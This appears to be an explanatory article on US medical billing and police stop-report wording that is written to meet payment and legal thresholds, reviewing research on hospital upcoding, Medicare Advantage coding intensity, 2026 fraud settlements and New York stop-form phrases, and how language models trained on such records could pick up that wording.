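# Language models trained on records written to meet billing and legal thresholds

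## Records written to meet a threshold

In the United States, doctors and police officers write many of their records under rules that attach consequences to wording, which can affect how much a hospital earns for a stay or whether a court accepts a street stop as lawful. For example, a doctor could write of a patient that "her oxygen saturation was 88 percent on room air, and she was taking up to 32 breaths a minute," or that "she has acute hypoxic respiratory failure." Both statements may well be true, but the first reports observations and the second gives a diagnosis, which a doctor has to write before the hospital can put the condition on its bill. The figures come from a sample case in *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), a guide from AHIMA and ACDIS, two American associations whose members review and code medical records. In that case, the doctor names the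 diagnosis only after a reviewer asks what condition is under treatment.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and note-writing software, learn from large amounts of text. A model trained on thousands of notes containing "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" might learn to use the phrase for any breathless patient, including those who do not have the condition.

A *threshold* is a legal, billing or regulatory test that a record must pass to allow an action, such as a payment or a lawful search. A *threshold term* is a word or phrase that helps a record pass that test.

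### How US medicine pays for a written diagnosis

After a hospital stay or an office visit, a coder reads the notes and assigns codes from ICD-10-CM, the American catalogue of diagnoses. The coder does not examine the patient and mostly accepts the doctor's diagnosis. Under the federal coding rules, CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), a provider's statement that the patient has a condition is "sufficient" for the code, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. If the notes conflict, the coder must ask the provider.

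Under the same rules, a dietitian may record a patient's body mass index, and the coder may use that number, but only the physician or another practitioner legally accountable for diagnosing the patient can write the diagnosis of "obesity". A chart can therefore show a body mass index of 41 on every page and still lack the diagnosis the coder needs.

Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, pays hospitals a set amount per stay. CMS's *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* explains that this amount is based on the average resources hospitals use nationally for similar patients. The cost of treating a particular patient therefore usually does not change it. Software sorts each stay into a payment group. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), a primer from the commission that advises Congress on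 Medicare, counts 346 base groups. Most split into two or three according to whether the patient also had a complication or a second illness, and how serious it was, making 772 groups in all.

Medicare sets the payment for a stay by multiplying a base amount by the group's weight. For fiscal year 2026 the base was $6,753 for operating costs plus $524 for capital, or $7,277. An extra half point of weight therefore adds roughly $3,600 before local and other adjustments. CMS's *Defining the Medicare Severity Diagnosis Related Groups (MS-DRGs), Version 43.1* (2026) places a patient who survives a heart attack in group 280 with a major complication on record, 281 with a lesser one, and 282 with neither. The main diagnosis is the same in all three groups, so the secondary diagnoses determine the group and its weight.

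Doctors bill office visits by level, with higher levels for more complicated visits. To justify a higher level, the note has to show either harder medical decisions or more total time. Time spent on a separately billed procedure, such as removing a skin lesion, does not count toward the total, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians.

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover Medicare patients for a fixed monthly payment per member. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) puts enrollment at 55 percent of eligible patients in 2025. A flat payment would reward insurers for attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. To reduce that incentive, Medicare gives each member a risk score based on demographics and recorded diagnoses. According to American Action Forum's *Risk Adjustment and Coding in Medicare Advantage*, a score of 1.0 means a member's expected costs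 match the national average in traditional Medicare. The formula in MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage program payment system* (2025) multiplies a base rate by that score. If newly recorded illnesses raise a member's score from 1.0 to 1.2, the insurer receives a fifth more on the base rate, whether or not it spends more on that person's care.

### What a police stop requires

The legal test for a street stop comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, watched three men who seemed to be sizing up a store for a robbery. He stopped them, patted them down and found revolvers on two, including John Terry, who was convicted of carrying a concealed weapon. McFadden probably had too little evidence to obtain a warrant, according to the National Constitution Center's summary of the case, but the Court upheld the conviction. It held that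 police may stop a person they reasonably suspect of a crime, and may frisk that person if they reasonably believe he or she is armed.

To make a brief stop, an officer needs *reasonable suspicion*, which must be based on specific facts that the officer can state. This is a lower standard than the probable cause needed for an arrest, but the NYPD (2021) tells its officers in the Patrol Guide that "hunches or gut feelings are not sufficient". A frisk requires reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous.

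New York also recognizes a lesser encounter, in which an officer with a "founded suspicion" may ask accusatory questions but may not detain anyone. Walking away does not raise the level of suspicion, but if the person runs, the officer may chase and stop them. An officer who writes "fled" about a man who left at a brisk walk has therefore recorded grounds for a chase and a stop that the man's actual conduct did not provide.

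The officer's report matters so much because the legal test depends on what the officer knew at the time, and the officer writes that down afterwards. People who were not there then judge the stop from that report. NYPD Monitor's *Twenty-Sixth Report of the Independent Monitor* (2025), from the court-appointed overseer of the department's stops, describes how internal auditors sample stop reports from every command to decide whether each stop, frisk or search had a sufficient legal basis. Body cameras now provide a partial check, since they can show where a man put his hand but not what the officer took the movement to mean.

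A medical coder can act on the doctor's diagnosis alone, whereas a stock phrase in a police report, such as "furtive movement", is meant to persuade a judge or an auditor, who may find it insufficient. Doctors and police officers both have a reason to learn which words help meet the threshold.

### How honest writers pick up the words

A note such as "low sats, started O2" has enough detail for the next doctor but not for the coder. In many hospitals a reviewer then sends a *query*, a question that cites findings from the chart and asks the doctor to clarify the condition. AHIMA and ACDIS set strict limits on queries, which may not mention payment. The reviewer may cite a heart rate of 120 or a hemoglobin of 10, but may not call them "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat) or "anemia". The query's visible title may be "respiratory status" but not "acute hypoxic respiratory failure".

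These limits protect the doctor's judgment about the patient in question, but they probably do less to keep queries from shaping the doctor's writing habits. A doctor who has answered fifty queries will have noticed which words end the queries, and may start using those words unprompted. This can happen even if nobody mentions money, although the two associations openly list reimbursement and preventing insurers' denials among the uses of the query process.

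Templates go further and supply the wording. One of the sample queries concerns a patient with chronic lung disease who uses oxygen at home. It offers the doctor a single named diagnosis, "Chronic respiratory failure", and a space for some other explanation. The guide permits this because it requires only one clinically valid option and a way to answer differently, and the named diagnosis fits the findings. But a doctor who ticks it is using someone else's wording. Police forms can do the same. For years, New York's stop form gave officers printed reasons to check, including "furtive movements".

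Supervisors can also send a report back for more detail, but they may not do so often. NYPD Monitor's *Monitor's 2025 End of Year Report* (2026) found that New York sergeants, lieutenants and other reviewers judged 99 percent of stops compliant in the first half of 2025, while both the department's auditors and the monitor's team found substantial non-compliance. The audits there may put more pressure on the wording of reports than supervisors do, since each command has to review its audit results, address the deficiencies and report what it did to improve.

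### Four practices that look alike in the data

Suppose a hospital starts reporting acute respiratory failure twice as often, with no obvious change in its patients. Four practices could produce that rise, and the billing data alone would not show which was responsible.

The most obvious way to make a record meet a threshold is to invent facts. A doctor might record labored breathing in a patient who was chatting comfortably, or a police officer might write that a man reached for his waistband when his hands never left his phone.

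Stretching means describing something real but ambiguous with a term that meets the threshold. The patient on home oxygen in the sample query normally has a saturation between 88 and 92 percent, so a reading of 89 is typical for that patient, and calling it "acute respiratory failure" would be stretching. Describing a brisk walk as "fled" in a police report is the same practice.

Writers can make a record meet a threshold by choosing which facts to include, even when every sentence is true. A clinician might note the one low oxygen reading and omit the normal breathing rate and the better readings an hour later. A police officer might write in a stop report that a man kept looking down the road and leave out that he was standing at a bus stop.

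*Fuller capture* means recording true and billable facts that earlier notes left out. The breathless patient at the start of this section is an example. She came in with pneumonia and was straining to breathe, and staff were treating her low oxygen, but her admission diagnosis was only pneumonia. Adding respiratory failure raises the payment and makes the chart more accurate. An officer does something similar by adding, at a sergeant's prompting, that the man matched a radio description, provided the officer knew of the description before making the stop.

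*Upcoding* means recording a diagnosis or service level that pays more than the facts justify. Fierce Healthcare's *The feds will overpay Medicare Advantage plans by $76B this year*, for instance, applies the word to insurers that submit unsupported diagnoses. Invention to raise a bill is upcoding, and stretching and selection become upcoding when the full facts would not justify the code. Fuller capture is not upcoding, even if it raises the bill. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs *independent evidence*, a source that the record's writer did not compose, such as video, laboratory values or the treatment given. Such evidence is useful for detecting invention but less conclusive about stretching, because two competent doctors can look at the same oxygen reading and disagree about the diagnosis.

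Fuller capture also makes the subject contested. Diagnoses recorded for Medicare Advantage members run higher than for similar patients in traditional Medicare, a gap called *coding intensity*. Insurers can reply that doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to list every illness, so the extra diagnoses may be real ones that the comparison group is missing. MedPAC accepts more comprehensive documentation as one cause of the gap and names fraudulent data as another, but says that separating all the causes is difficult and in many cases impossible with the data available. It argues for lower payments whatever the cause, because higher coding makes Medicare pay more than the same patients would have cost in the traditional program. Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group on the insurers' side, disputes the comparison itself. Its *MedPAC Analysis Highlights Progress, Still Needs to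 Account for Differences* (2026) argues that the commission still misses fundamental differences between the two programs.

MedPAC's argument is a good one about budgets, but it leaves open whether a given patient had the illness in the chart, which is what matters for a language model that learns from the chart. Software that writes notes raises the same difficulty. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the investigative office of Congress, warns that AI note-taking and coding tools could raise health spending if they capture more diagnoses and services than older methods. If a clinic's bills rise after it installs such a tool, the cause could be false wording in the notes, but it could equally be that the tool records what tired doctors used to leave out.

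### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program with many adjustable values, often billions, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. In *pretraining*, developers run it over an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the values to make the word or fragment that came next more probable. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as several thousand transcripts of medical visits, each with its finished note. Many developers also train with a *reward*, which is a score that people or another program give to the model's text. The algorithm then adjusts the values to make high-scoring text more likely. The score usually reflects something like helpfulness or accuracy, but a developer could also base it on how rarely doctors edit a draft, or on whether the insurer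 paid. After training, the values normally stay fixed, and people direct the model by *prompting*, which means giving it instructions and material to work from. A clinic's prompt might contain a transcript, a note template and a request to document the visit so that it supports the bill. A threshold term in the finished note may therefore come from the template and have little to do with the records on which the model trained.

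## Upcoding in hospital and insurance records

Economists began testing whether hospitals exaggerate illness long before software drafted clinical notes. Most of them worked from billing data without charts, so they could not check whether a particular patient had the complication on the bill. Instead, they compared groups of patients who were probably about equally sick but whose illnesses were recorded by people with different amounts of money at stake. If the codes differ between the groups, payment is the most likely reason. A researcher can run similar comparisons on a language model, for instance by changing only the insurer in the prompt.

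Hospitals and insurers reply to such findings that newer records include illness that older ones left out. This explanation has some merit. Medicare used to reimburse hospitals for what they spent, so a diagnosis missing from the record cost them nothing. According to The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012), Medicare expected some rise in the codes when it began paying by diagnosis in the 1980s, because hospitals had recorded diagnoses so poorly until then. Each comparison below has to account for more complete recording as well as the possibility that patients got sicker.

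### What documentation specialists do

Many of the extra codes start with a clinical documentation specialist, often a nurse by training, who reads charts while patients are still in the hospital and asks doctors about conditions missing from their notes.

A man who has survived a heart attack might have a blood sodium of 131 on his first morning in the hospital, which is mildly low, since laboratories usually treat 135 to 145 as normal. The doctor writes "Na 131, recheck tomorrow." A coder cannot code the low sodium from that note, because federal coding rules do not allow a code for an abnormal laboratory result unless the provider indicates that it is clinically significant. A documentation specialist therefore sends the doctor a query that lists the reading and the repeat test and asks what condition, if any, the doctor was evaluating. The choices might be "hyponatremia" (low blood sodium),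 a finding of no clinical significance, and a blank line for another answer.

Medicare has long counted hyponatremia as a lesser complication. If the doctor ticks it and the chart contains no other qualifying complication, the stay moves from payment group 282, for heart attacks without complications, to group 281. At the 2026 base amount, the hospital receives about $728 more for each 0.1 difference between the two groups' weights.

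Whether "hyponatremia" is accurate depends on what lay behind "recheck tomorrow." If the doctor stopped a water pill and limited the man's fluids because of the reading, the new word makes the record more complete. If the hospital runs the same blood panel on every patient every morning and nobody acted on the 131, the query has added an illness to the record based on a passing number. The laboratory value is the same in both cases, so a reviewer would have to check the treatment to tell them apart, but the billing data include neither the laboratory value nor the treatment.

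Specialists can also question a diagnosis that the findings do not support. An accurate record needs both these queries and the ones that add diagnoses, but the hospital gains revenue from the additions.

### Hospitals with different owners

In the 1990s, Medicare paid hospitals about $2,000 more for a patient with a "respiratory infection" than for one with "pneumonia," and the two categories are often hard to tell apart. In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner (2001) measured how often hospitals put these respiratory admissions into the most expensive payment group. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed not-for-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership. The study was published in a journal as *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership* (2004).

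The reasoning is that a for-profit hospital's owners can keep the extra revenue, so it should be more willing to risk a lawsuit or damage to its reputation. An aging population or a general improvement in record-keeping should raise the share at all hospitals. On that view, the 13-point gap between the two stable groups reflects their different incentives. The cause of the 10-point rise at the not-for-profits remains unclear because the study has no comparison group of hospitals without a financial motive.

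All this assumes that patients changed in much the same way at every kind of hospital. That assumption is weakest for the converting hospitals, which had the largest number, because a new owner changes more than billing. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, found that in the first year or two after such conversions, staffing fell and more patients died, while profits rose markedly. They interpreted the deaths as a decline in the quality of care. But if the hospitals were also admitting a different mix of patients, some of the 37 points could reflect real illness.

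Silverman and Skinner report that use of the top group fell significantly after 1996, following lawsuits and bad publicity. This fall is harder to explain by changes in patients' health, since lawsuits against a hospital chain were unlikely to improve elderly people's lungs. It still does not prove that the earlier codes were false, because hospitals might have become more cautious and stopped billing for some respiratory infections that their patients did have.

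The design also only partly answers the hospitals' reply. Hospitals are unlikely to have all been catching up on their record-keeping to the same degree, because for-profits would have needed unusually poor records to begin with. But the design cannot rule out that for-profits searched harder for real diagnoses, since they had more to gain from finding them.

Silverman and Skinner also found some evidence that not-for-profit hospitals in markets with many for-profit hospitals were almost as likely as their competitors to use the highest-paying diagnosis group. A developer who chose training notes only from not-for-profit hospitals to avoid wording influenced by upcoding would probably still get some of it.

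### A change in the premium for complications

Hospital owners differ in many ways besides how strongly they pursue profit. A change in the payment rules allows a cleaner test, since the same hospitals keep treating the same sorts of patients and only the prices change. But Medicare usually changes a price because the cost of care has changed. If it pays more for a condition whose patients have become sicker, researchers can't tell whether the codes changed because of the higher payment or the sicker patients.

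The economist Leemore Dafny avoided this problem in a 2005 study by examining a 1988 change to Medicare's prices. *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the change. About 40 percent of Medicare's payment codes then came in pairs. The top code in a pair covered patients who had complications or were at least 70 years old, and the bottom code covered everyone else. Medicare's analysts noticed that patients without complications cost about the same at any age, so they dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. On average, prices rose by 11 percent for the top codes and fell by 6 percent for the bottom codes.

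Those percentages understate the change in the incentive. If a top code had paid $5,000 and its partner $4,000, the premium for a complication would have been $1,000. After average changes, the two would pay $5,550 and $3,760, raising the premium to $1,790.

Dafny examined a 20 percent sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals moved patients toward the codes whose prices had risen most, earning them an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year in extra payments. For-profit hospitals were more likely to do this.

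The link to the size of the premium matters because the rule change also gave hospitals an innocent reason to record more complications. Before 1988, a 75-year-old went into the top code with or without a complication, so there was little point in recording one. Once the age rule was gone, a careful hospital would start listing complications that its older patients had had all along. That more complete recording should have appeared across the paired codes generally, so it does not readily explain why recorded complications increased fastest where they paid most.

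Dafny also checked whether the patients had changed. In the affected diagnoses she found little sign of more admissions, longer stays, more surgery, more days in intensive care or more deaths. This is evidence against the explanation that patients had become sicker. It is weaker evidence against the hospitals' reply that they were recording complications they had previously left out, because doctors would already have been treating those complications. The price pattern does not settle the matter completely either, because a hospital with limited staff to review charts would sensibly assign them where a missed complication costs the most.

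The estimate's weakest assumption is that nothing else happened around 1988 to raise complications specifically in the diagnoses with the largest new premiums. Such a selective coincidence seems unlikely, which makes this the most persuasive of the hospital studies on the narrower claim that payment affects which codes hospitals record.

### Hospital coding from 2011 to 2019

Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) provide a more recent estimate in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, though their method is less decisive because they had no rule change to exploit. They used data on nearly 38 million stays at 553 hospitals in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin to estimate how many patients hospitals would have placed at the highest severity level if coding habits had not changed.

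The researchers used hospital stays from a base year to estimate how a patient's age, sex, race, insurer, earlier illnesses, length of stay and hospital predicted a top-severity code. They then applied the same formula to patients in later years. Top-severity stays rose 41 percent, from 17.2 per 1,000 residents in 2011 to 24.2 in 2019. The formula predicted a rise of 13 percent, to 19.4. Measured changes in the patients or their stays therefore accounted for about a third of the growth, and the data did not explain the rest.

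The authors estimated that this unexplained part cost $14.6 billion in 2019, of which private health plans paid $5.8 billion and Medicare $4.6 billion. They assumed that each extra top-level stay would otherwise have been coded one level lower, calculated that the higher coding raised payment weights by 1.7 percent overall, and applied that increase to national spending. The American Hospital Association objected that the study had data from only five states and said that several trends had probably contributed to the growth, according to Audacy's *Hospital billing practices create billions in extra payments*. The first objection has some force, since the share of stays that had moved up a level was 3.6 percent in New York but 14.5 percent in Washington.

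Crespin and colleagues call their figure an upper bound, since patients may have become sicker in ways that billing data do not show. But the figure could also be too low. Their measure of earlier illness comes from recorded diagnoses, and it rose by 14 percent between 2011 and 2015 and by 19 percent between 2016 and 2019. If hospitals were also listing chronic conditions more freely, the formula would have counted some of that as worse health and predicted too many severe cases. The average stay remained at 4.9 days, which would be odd if patients were getting so much sicker.

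Among patients admitted with ordinary pneumonia, the share who also had a code for acute respiratory failure with low oxygen rose from 9.0 percent in 2016 to 16.7 percent in 2019. Among heart failure patients, the share with a code for a sudden worsening of one specific type of heart failure rose from 2.7 percent to 20.6 percent over the same period. Patients' hearts did not change that much in three years. Federal guidance issued in 2017 explained how to use the codes that name the type of heart failure, so much of this rise could come from doctors specifying a type they used to leave out. The authors cite the guidance as a possible cause, along with the spread of electronic records, which 28 percent of hospitals used in certified form in 2011 and 96 percent in 2019.

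Crespin and colleagues also use "upcoding" for any systematic shift to higher severity, accurate or not, while federal agencies reserve the word for fraud. The $14.6 billion therefore includes both fraud and more complete recording of patients' conditions. Crespin and colleagues could not separate the two, but they cite another team's estimate that detected fraud in Medicare hospital payments was about $650 million a year. That would make fraud the smaller part, although the estimate excludes undetected fraud.

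### The same people under two payers

Medicare Advantage allows a third comparison, because the diagnoses that raise a private insurer's payment do not affect most payments to doctors in traditional Medicare. Ideally, researchers would compare the diagnoses recorded for the same person under both systems in the same year. Nobody is in both at once, so they have to estimate which diagnoses would have been recorded under the other system.

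People choose between traditional Medicare and private plans, so a difference in average risk scores between the two groups may reflect who joined each one. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, therefore looked at the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county, across both systems, from 2006 to 2011. When healthy people move from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the average rises in traditional Medicare and falls in the private plan, but the county's population is no sicker than before. The county's average should rise only if private insurers give the same people higher scores.

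Suppose everyone in a county would have a risk score of 1.0 in traditional Medicare, but private insurers record the same people at 1.1. With a fifth of the county in private plans, the average score is 1.02, and with two-fifths it is 1.04. More generally, if insurers raise scores by a fraction *k* and enroll a share *s* of the county, the average is 1 + *ks*. So *k* is the rate at which the average rises as *s* grows.

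Geruso and Layton estimated the increase at 6 to 16 percent. They also found more intense coding where insurers and doctors belonged to the same organization, which makes sense because insurers depend on doctors to write diagnoses.

Their method assumes that a county's true health does not happen to worsen for unrelated reasons as its private enrollment grows. Timing provides a partial check on this assumption. Medicare calculates a score from the previous year's diagnoses, so a new member arrives with a score based on traditional Medicare records, and the insurer's coding should take effect a year later. The increase did follow that delay, and there is no particular reason to expect the same delay from a real decline in health.

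This comparison is strong evidence against the claim that private plans have sicker members, but much weaker evidence against the claim that traditional Medicare records leave out illnesses, because it uses those records as the baseline.

MedPAC, whose figures are quoted most often in this dispute, projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14 percent, more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in the traditional program. It attributes $57 billion to *favorable selection*, meaning that private plans tend to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, and $22 billion to coding. A saving of about $3 billion elsewhere offsets part of this. News reports often wrongly attribute the whole $76 billion to upcoding.

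The coding estimate starts from a projection that members' scores will be about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The law requires Medicare to cut the scores by at least 5.9 percent to allow for this, which leaves a gap of about 4 percent. In 2024, the gap before the cut was 14 percent. It has narrowed mostly because Medicare finished phasing in a new scoring formula designed to reduce the effect of coding differences on payment, so the narrowing does not show that doctors have become more restrained in what they write.

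MedPAC's method is simpler than Geruso and Layton's and relies on a stronger assumption. It compares people with similar demographic characteristics and, as MedPAC (2026) acknowledges, attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding rather than to worse health among private members. The two methods give broadly similar results, which is reassuring, although they cover different years and scoring formulas.

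Insurers dispute the size of the gap. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, which put coding intensity at 1.5 to 2 percent, against MedPAC's 10 percent. The difference is probably smaller. The 10 percent matches MedPAC's March 2025 estimate after the legal cut (16 percent before it), but MedPAC's estimate for 2026 is about 4 percent after the cut. If the CMS number also allows for the cut, the two sides are now only two or three points apart. The insurers' trade association, AHIP, makes a weaker case in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), treating the agency's decision to keep the cut at 5.9 percent as a rebuttal of MedPAC. But 5.9 percent is the legal minimum and CMS has never gone above it, so the decision is little evidence of how large the gap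 is.

Differences among the insurers may be more informative than the average. MedPAC estimates that in 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the 5.9 percent cut, while eight companies averaged more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare. All the insurers were paid under the same formula and measured against the same supposedly incomplete records. Unless their members differ a great deal in health, either the low coders are missing a lot of real illness or the high coders are recording illness their members don't have.

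### The enforcement cases of 2026

Prosecutors and auditors can read patients' charts, which most economists could not. In January 2026 affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and medical group, agreed to pay $556 million over diagnoses that the government said were invalid. According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, Kaiser searched members' medical histories for conditions it had not yet billed and sent doctors queries urging them to add these to notes of past visits, sometimes more than a year later. The government also alleged that Kaiser tied bonuses to diagnosis targets and told doctors that missing diagnoses cost them money. Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026) reports that Kaiser did not admit liability.

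A query about a current hospital patient, like the one on low sodium, asks the doctor about a condition he or she is still treating. The alleged Kaiser queries asked doctors to amend their records of past visits, which they might barely remember. The government said that many of the added diagnoses had nothing to do with those visits. Medicare's rules require that a diagnosis recorded for an office visit be one that needed or affected care at that visit.

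The Villages Health System, a Florida medical group, went further and returned to patients' files months later to add diagnoses, according to Central Florida Public Media's *The Villages Health’s $541 million settlement highlights the cost of ‘upcoding’* (2026). It reported itself to the government and agreed in August to pay $541.5 million. Some of the codes rested on amendments that the treating doctor had neither started nor approved, according to WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026), a law firm's review of that month's cases. The same review covers Complete Health, which paid about $14 million. The government alleged that the company had circulated incorrect guidance to its doctors and coders on reporting drug and alcohol dependence and several psychiatric disorders. Such guidance could lead many doctors to put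 the same error in their notes while believing they were following the rules.

In October the AIDS Healthcare Foundation agreed to pay $1.44 million over allegations that it had submitted false or invalid codes or failed to delete them, according to the Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M* (2026). Deletions help test the claim that extra coding only adds diagnoses that were missed earlier. An organization that reviews old charts for accuracy should find some diagnoses to remove as well as some to add. If it only adds them, the record as a whole would come to overstate patients' illnesses even if every addition were true, because the old mistakes would remain.

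Settlements come from suspicious cases, so they cannot show how common upcoding is, and neither can targeted audits. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that two federal audits in September found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan. That is a large sum for two plans, but it cannot be used to estimate a national rate.

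Even reviewers who have the patient's chart often check only whether the note supports the code. This catches a diagnosis that has no supporting note or that was added a year late. It misses a diagnosis such as "hyponatremia" that a doctor wrote down the same day for a reading nobody acted on, because the note supports the code. Some investigations also examine the diagnosis itself. In another of the August settlements, with the home-care company Monogram Health, the government questioned whether diagnoses such as malnutrition and angina were clinically accurate. But a developer who trained a model only on notes that had passed a coding audit would have removed the codes without notes and kept the notes whose wording was wrong from the start.

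## Standard phrases in New York police stop reports

Researchers cannot tell from billing data whether a patient was really ill, but some of what police officers write is easier to check. When a New York officer reports stopping someone in a "high-crime area," a researcher can look up how many crimes people had reported there. The city's stop reports also span more than twenty years and a major revision of the form, so researchers can see what happened to the wording after courts and critics objected to it.

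### A form with printed reasons

Until 2003, New York police officers explained their stops in their own words. That year the city settled a lawsuit over its stops, *Daniels v. City of New York*, and agreed to a new form with boxes to tick. According to *Following the Script* (Fagan and Geller, 2015), the plaintiffs and the city chose the main reasons on the form together, using categories from court decisions and picking ones they expected to survive a constitutional challenge. The front of the form listed nine reasons, including "furtive movements," and had a space to write in another. The back listed additional circumstances, such as the time of day or a high incidence of crime in the area. The settlement was meant to make officers account for each stop, but it also gave them a printed list of terms for meeting the legal threshold.

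Officers used the form for nearly 5 million stops between 2004 and 2013. In about three-quarters of those stops, they had watched the person for less than two minutes. Supervisors wanted a steady supply of stops, and some threatened officers who made few.

Fagan and Geller analyzed 4.4 million stops from 2004 to 2012 (4.56 million in their tables). Many of the checkboxes on the stop form overlapped, so the researchers combined them into nine broader factors. For example, they merged "furtive movements," evasive answers and changing direction at the sight of an officer into a single "evasive/furtive" factor. They then charted how often officers used each factor in each quarter.

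Officers gave an average of 3.0 reasons per stop in 2004 and 3.8 in 2012. The share of stops with five or more reasons rose from 16.5 to 29.5 percent. Officers ticked a reason describing evasive or furtive behavior in about 40 percent of stops in 2004 and in more than 60 percent by 2011. Over the same years, their use of the "other" boxes, which required a written explanation, fell from nearly 30 percent to just under 20 percent.

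Fagan and Geller acknowledge that longer lists of reasons could reflect better training and closer attention to each stop. But officers paying closer attention would probably have written in more reasons under "other," so its declining use counts against that explanation. However, the share of stops with the drug-transaction box ticked stayed near 10 percent, which suggests that officers took some care with the more specific reasons.

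Fagan and Geller sorted police precincts into five groups by crime rate to check whether officers ticked the "high-crime area" box where crime was actually high. Officers were almost as likely to report a high-crime area in the safest fifth of precincts as in the most dangerous fifth. The researchers found much the same pattern when they used census tracts, which are far smaller than precincts. This makes it less likely that officers in safe precincts were simply making stops on the few blocks with high crime.

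They also tested whether the boxes helped explain how many stops each precinct made for a given type of crime, after accounting for its population, crime and police staffing. In five of seven analyses, the boxes raised the share of variation explained by 10 percentage points or less. For drug stops, they raised it from 29 to 52 percent, but one of the boxes was "actions indicative of engaging in drug transaction," which mostly restates the suspicion. This test is less convincing than the comparison of precincts because, if robbers behave in much the same way everywhere, even accurate descriptions of their behavior would do little to explain why one precinct makes more robbery stops than another.

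Fagan and Geller call the recurring combinations of reasons *scripts*, a term from the psychologist Robert Abelson. A script is a mental outline of a familiar kind of event, which a person uses to judge what to expect and what to do next. On their account, officers learn scripts from one another, and the scripts affect what officers notice as well as what they write. An officer could therefore sincerely tick "furtive movements" for a man who glanced at a patrol car. A reader cannot confirm that sincerity from the forms, because an officer who ticked the most convenient boxes at the end of a shift would leave a similar record.

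### "High-crime area" and actual crime

Much of the legal importance of the phrase "high-crime area" comes from *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that being in such an area can count toward reasonable suspicion but is not enough by itself. The Court did not say how large the area could be, how much crime was "high," or which crimes counted.

Grunwald and Fagan (2019), in *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, examined how New York officers used the phrase "high-crime area" in 2,455,030 stops from 2007 to 2012. They left out stops that began with a radio call, because those officers were looking for a particular person. They matched the remaining stops to crimes reported in the same precinct (about four square miles on average) and in the same census block group (about a twentieth of a square mile).

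Officers ticked the high-crime box in 59 percent of these stops (the article's introduction says 57 percent), more often than any other reason. In 98 percent of the city's block groups, they ticked it for at least 30 percent of stops.

Grunwald and Fagan then tried to predict from crime rates whether officers would tick the phrase. They tested rates for different types of crime, over periods from one month to two years, and for both sizes of area. Their best models had an *R-squared* of about 0.01, so crime rates explained about 1 percent of the variation in officers' use of the phrase.

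If each stop counts as 1 when the officer ticked the box and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.59. With no other information about a stop, the best guess is that average, which gives a mean squared error of 0.59 × 0.41, or about 0.24. An R-squared of 0.01 means that knowing the crime rates reduces this error by only 1 percent. The variance of the model's predictions is also 1 percent of 0.24, so their standard deviation is about 0.05. The model therefore typically puts the chance of a tick between 54 and 64 percent, whether crime rates are low or high.

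The figure is less damning than it sounds, because R-squared tends to be low for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose officers had ticked the box in 49 percent of stops in the safer half of the city and 69 percent in the more dangerous half. Most people would consider that a substantial difference, but the R-squared would be only about 0.04. The R-squared for the New York data was well below even that. In the fullest model, 12 of the 20 crime measures also had the wrong sign, with more crime associated with fewer ticks. When Grunwald and Fagan removed those measures and the ones that added little, the R-squared fell below 0.005.

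The officer's identity predicted use of the phrase much better than crime or the characteristics of suspects and neighborhoods did. Adding it to a model that already included those factors raised the R-squared from about 0.02 to 0.40. Among officers with at least 50 stops, roughly 21 percent ticked the box less than a quarter of the time, while 40 percent ticked it more than three-quarters of the time. These differences did not shrink when the researchers accounted for where the officers worked.

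The tick also partly reflects the racial makeup of the area. With the officer held constant, the chance of a tick was about 2 percentage points higher in the most violent block group than in the safest. It was about 4.5 points higher in a block group where all the residents were Black than in one where none were.

Officers made arrests and found weapons less often in stops where they ticked the high-crime box, although both should have been more common if the phrase pointed to real danger. They made an arrest in 6.6 percent of all stops, but the rate was 1.8 points lower when they ticked the box, or 0.7 points lower after the researchers accounted for the other reasons on the form. They found a weapon in 1.2 percent of stops, and the rate was 0.5 points lower with the phrase, or 0.2 points lower after accounting for the other reasons and the officer. They found other contraband equally often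 with or without the phrase.

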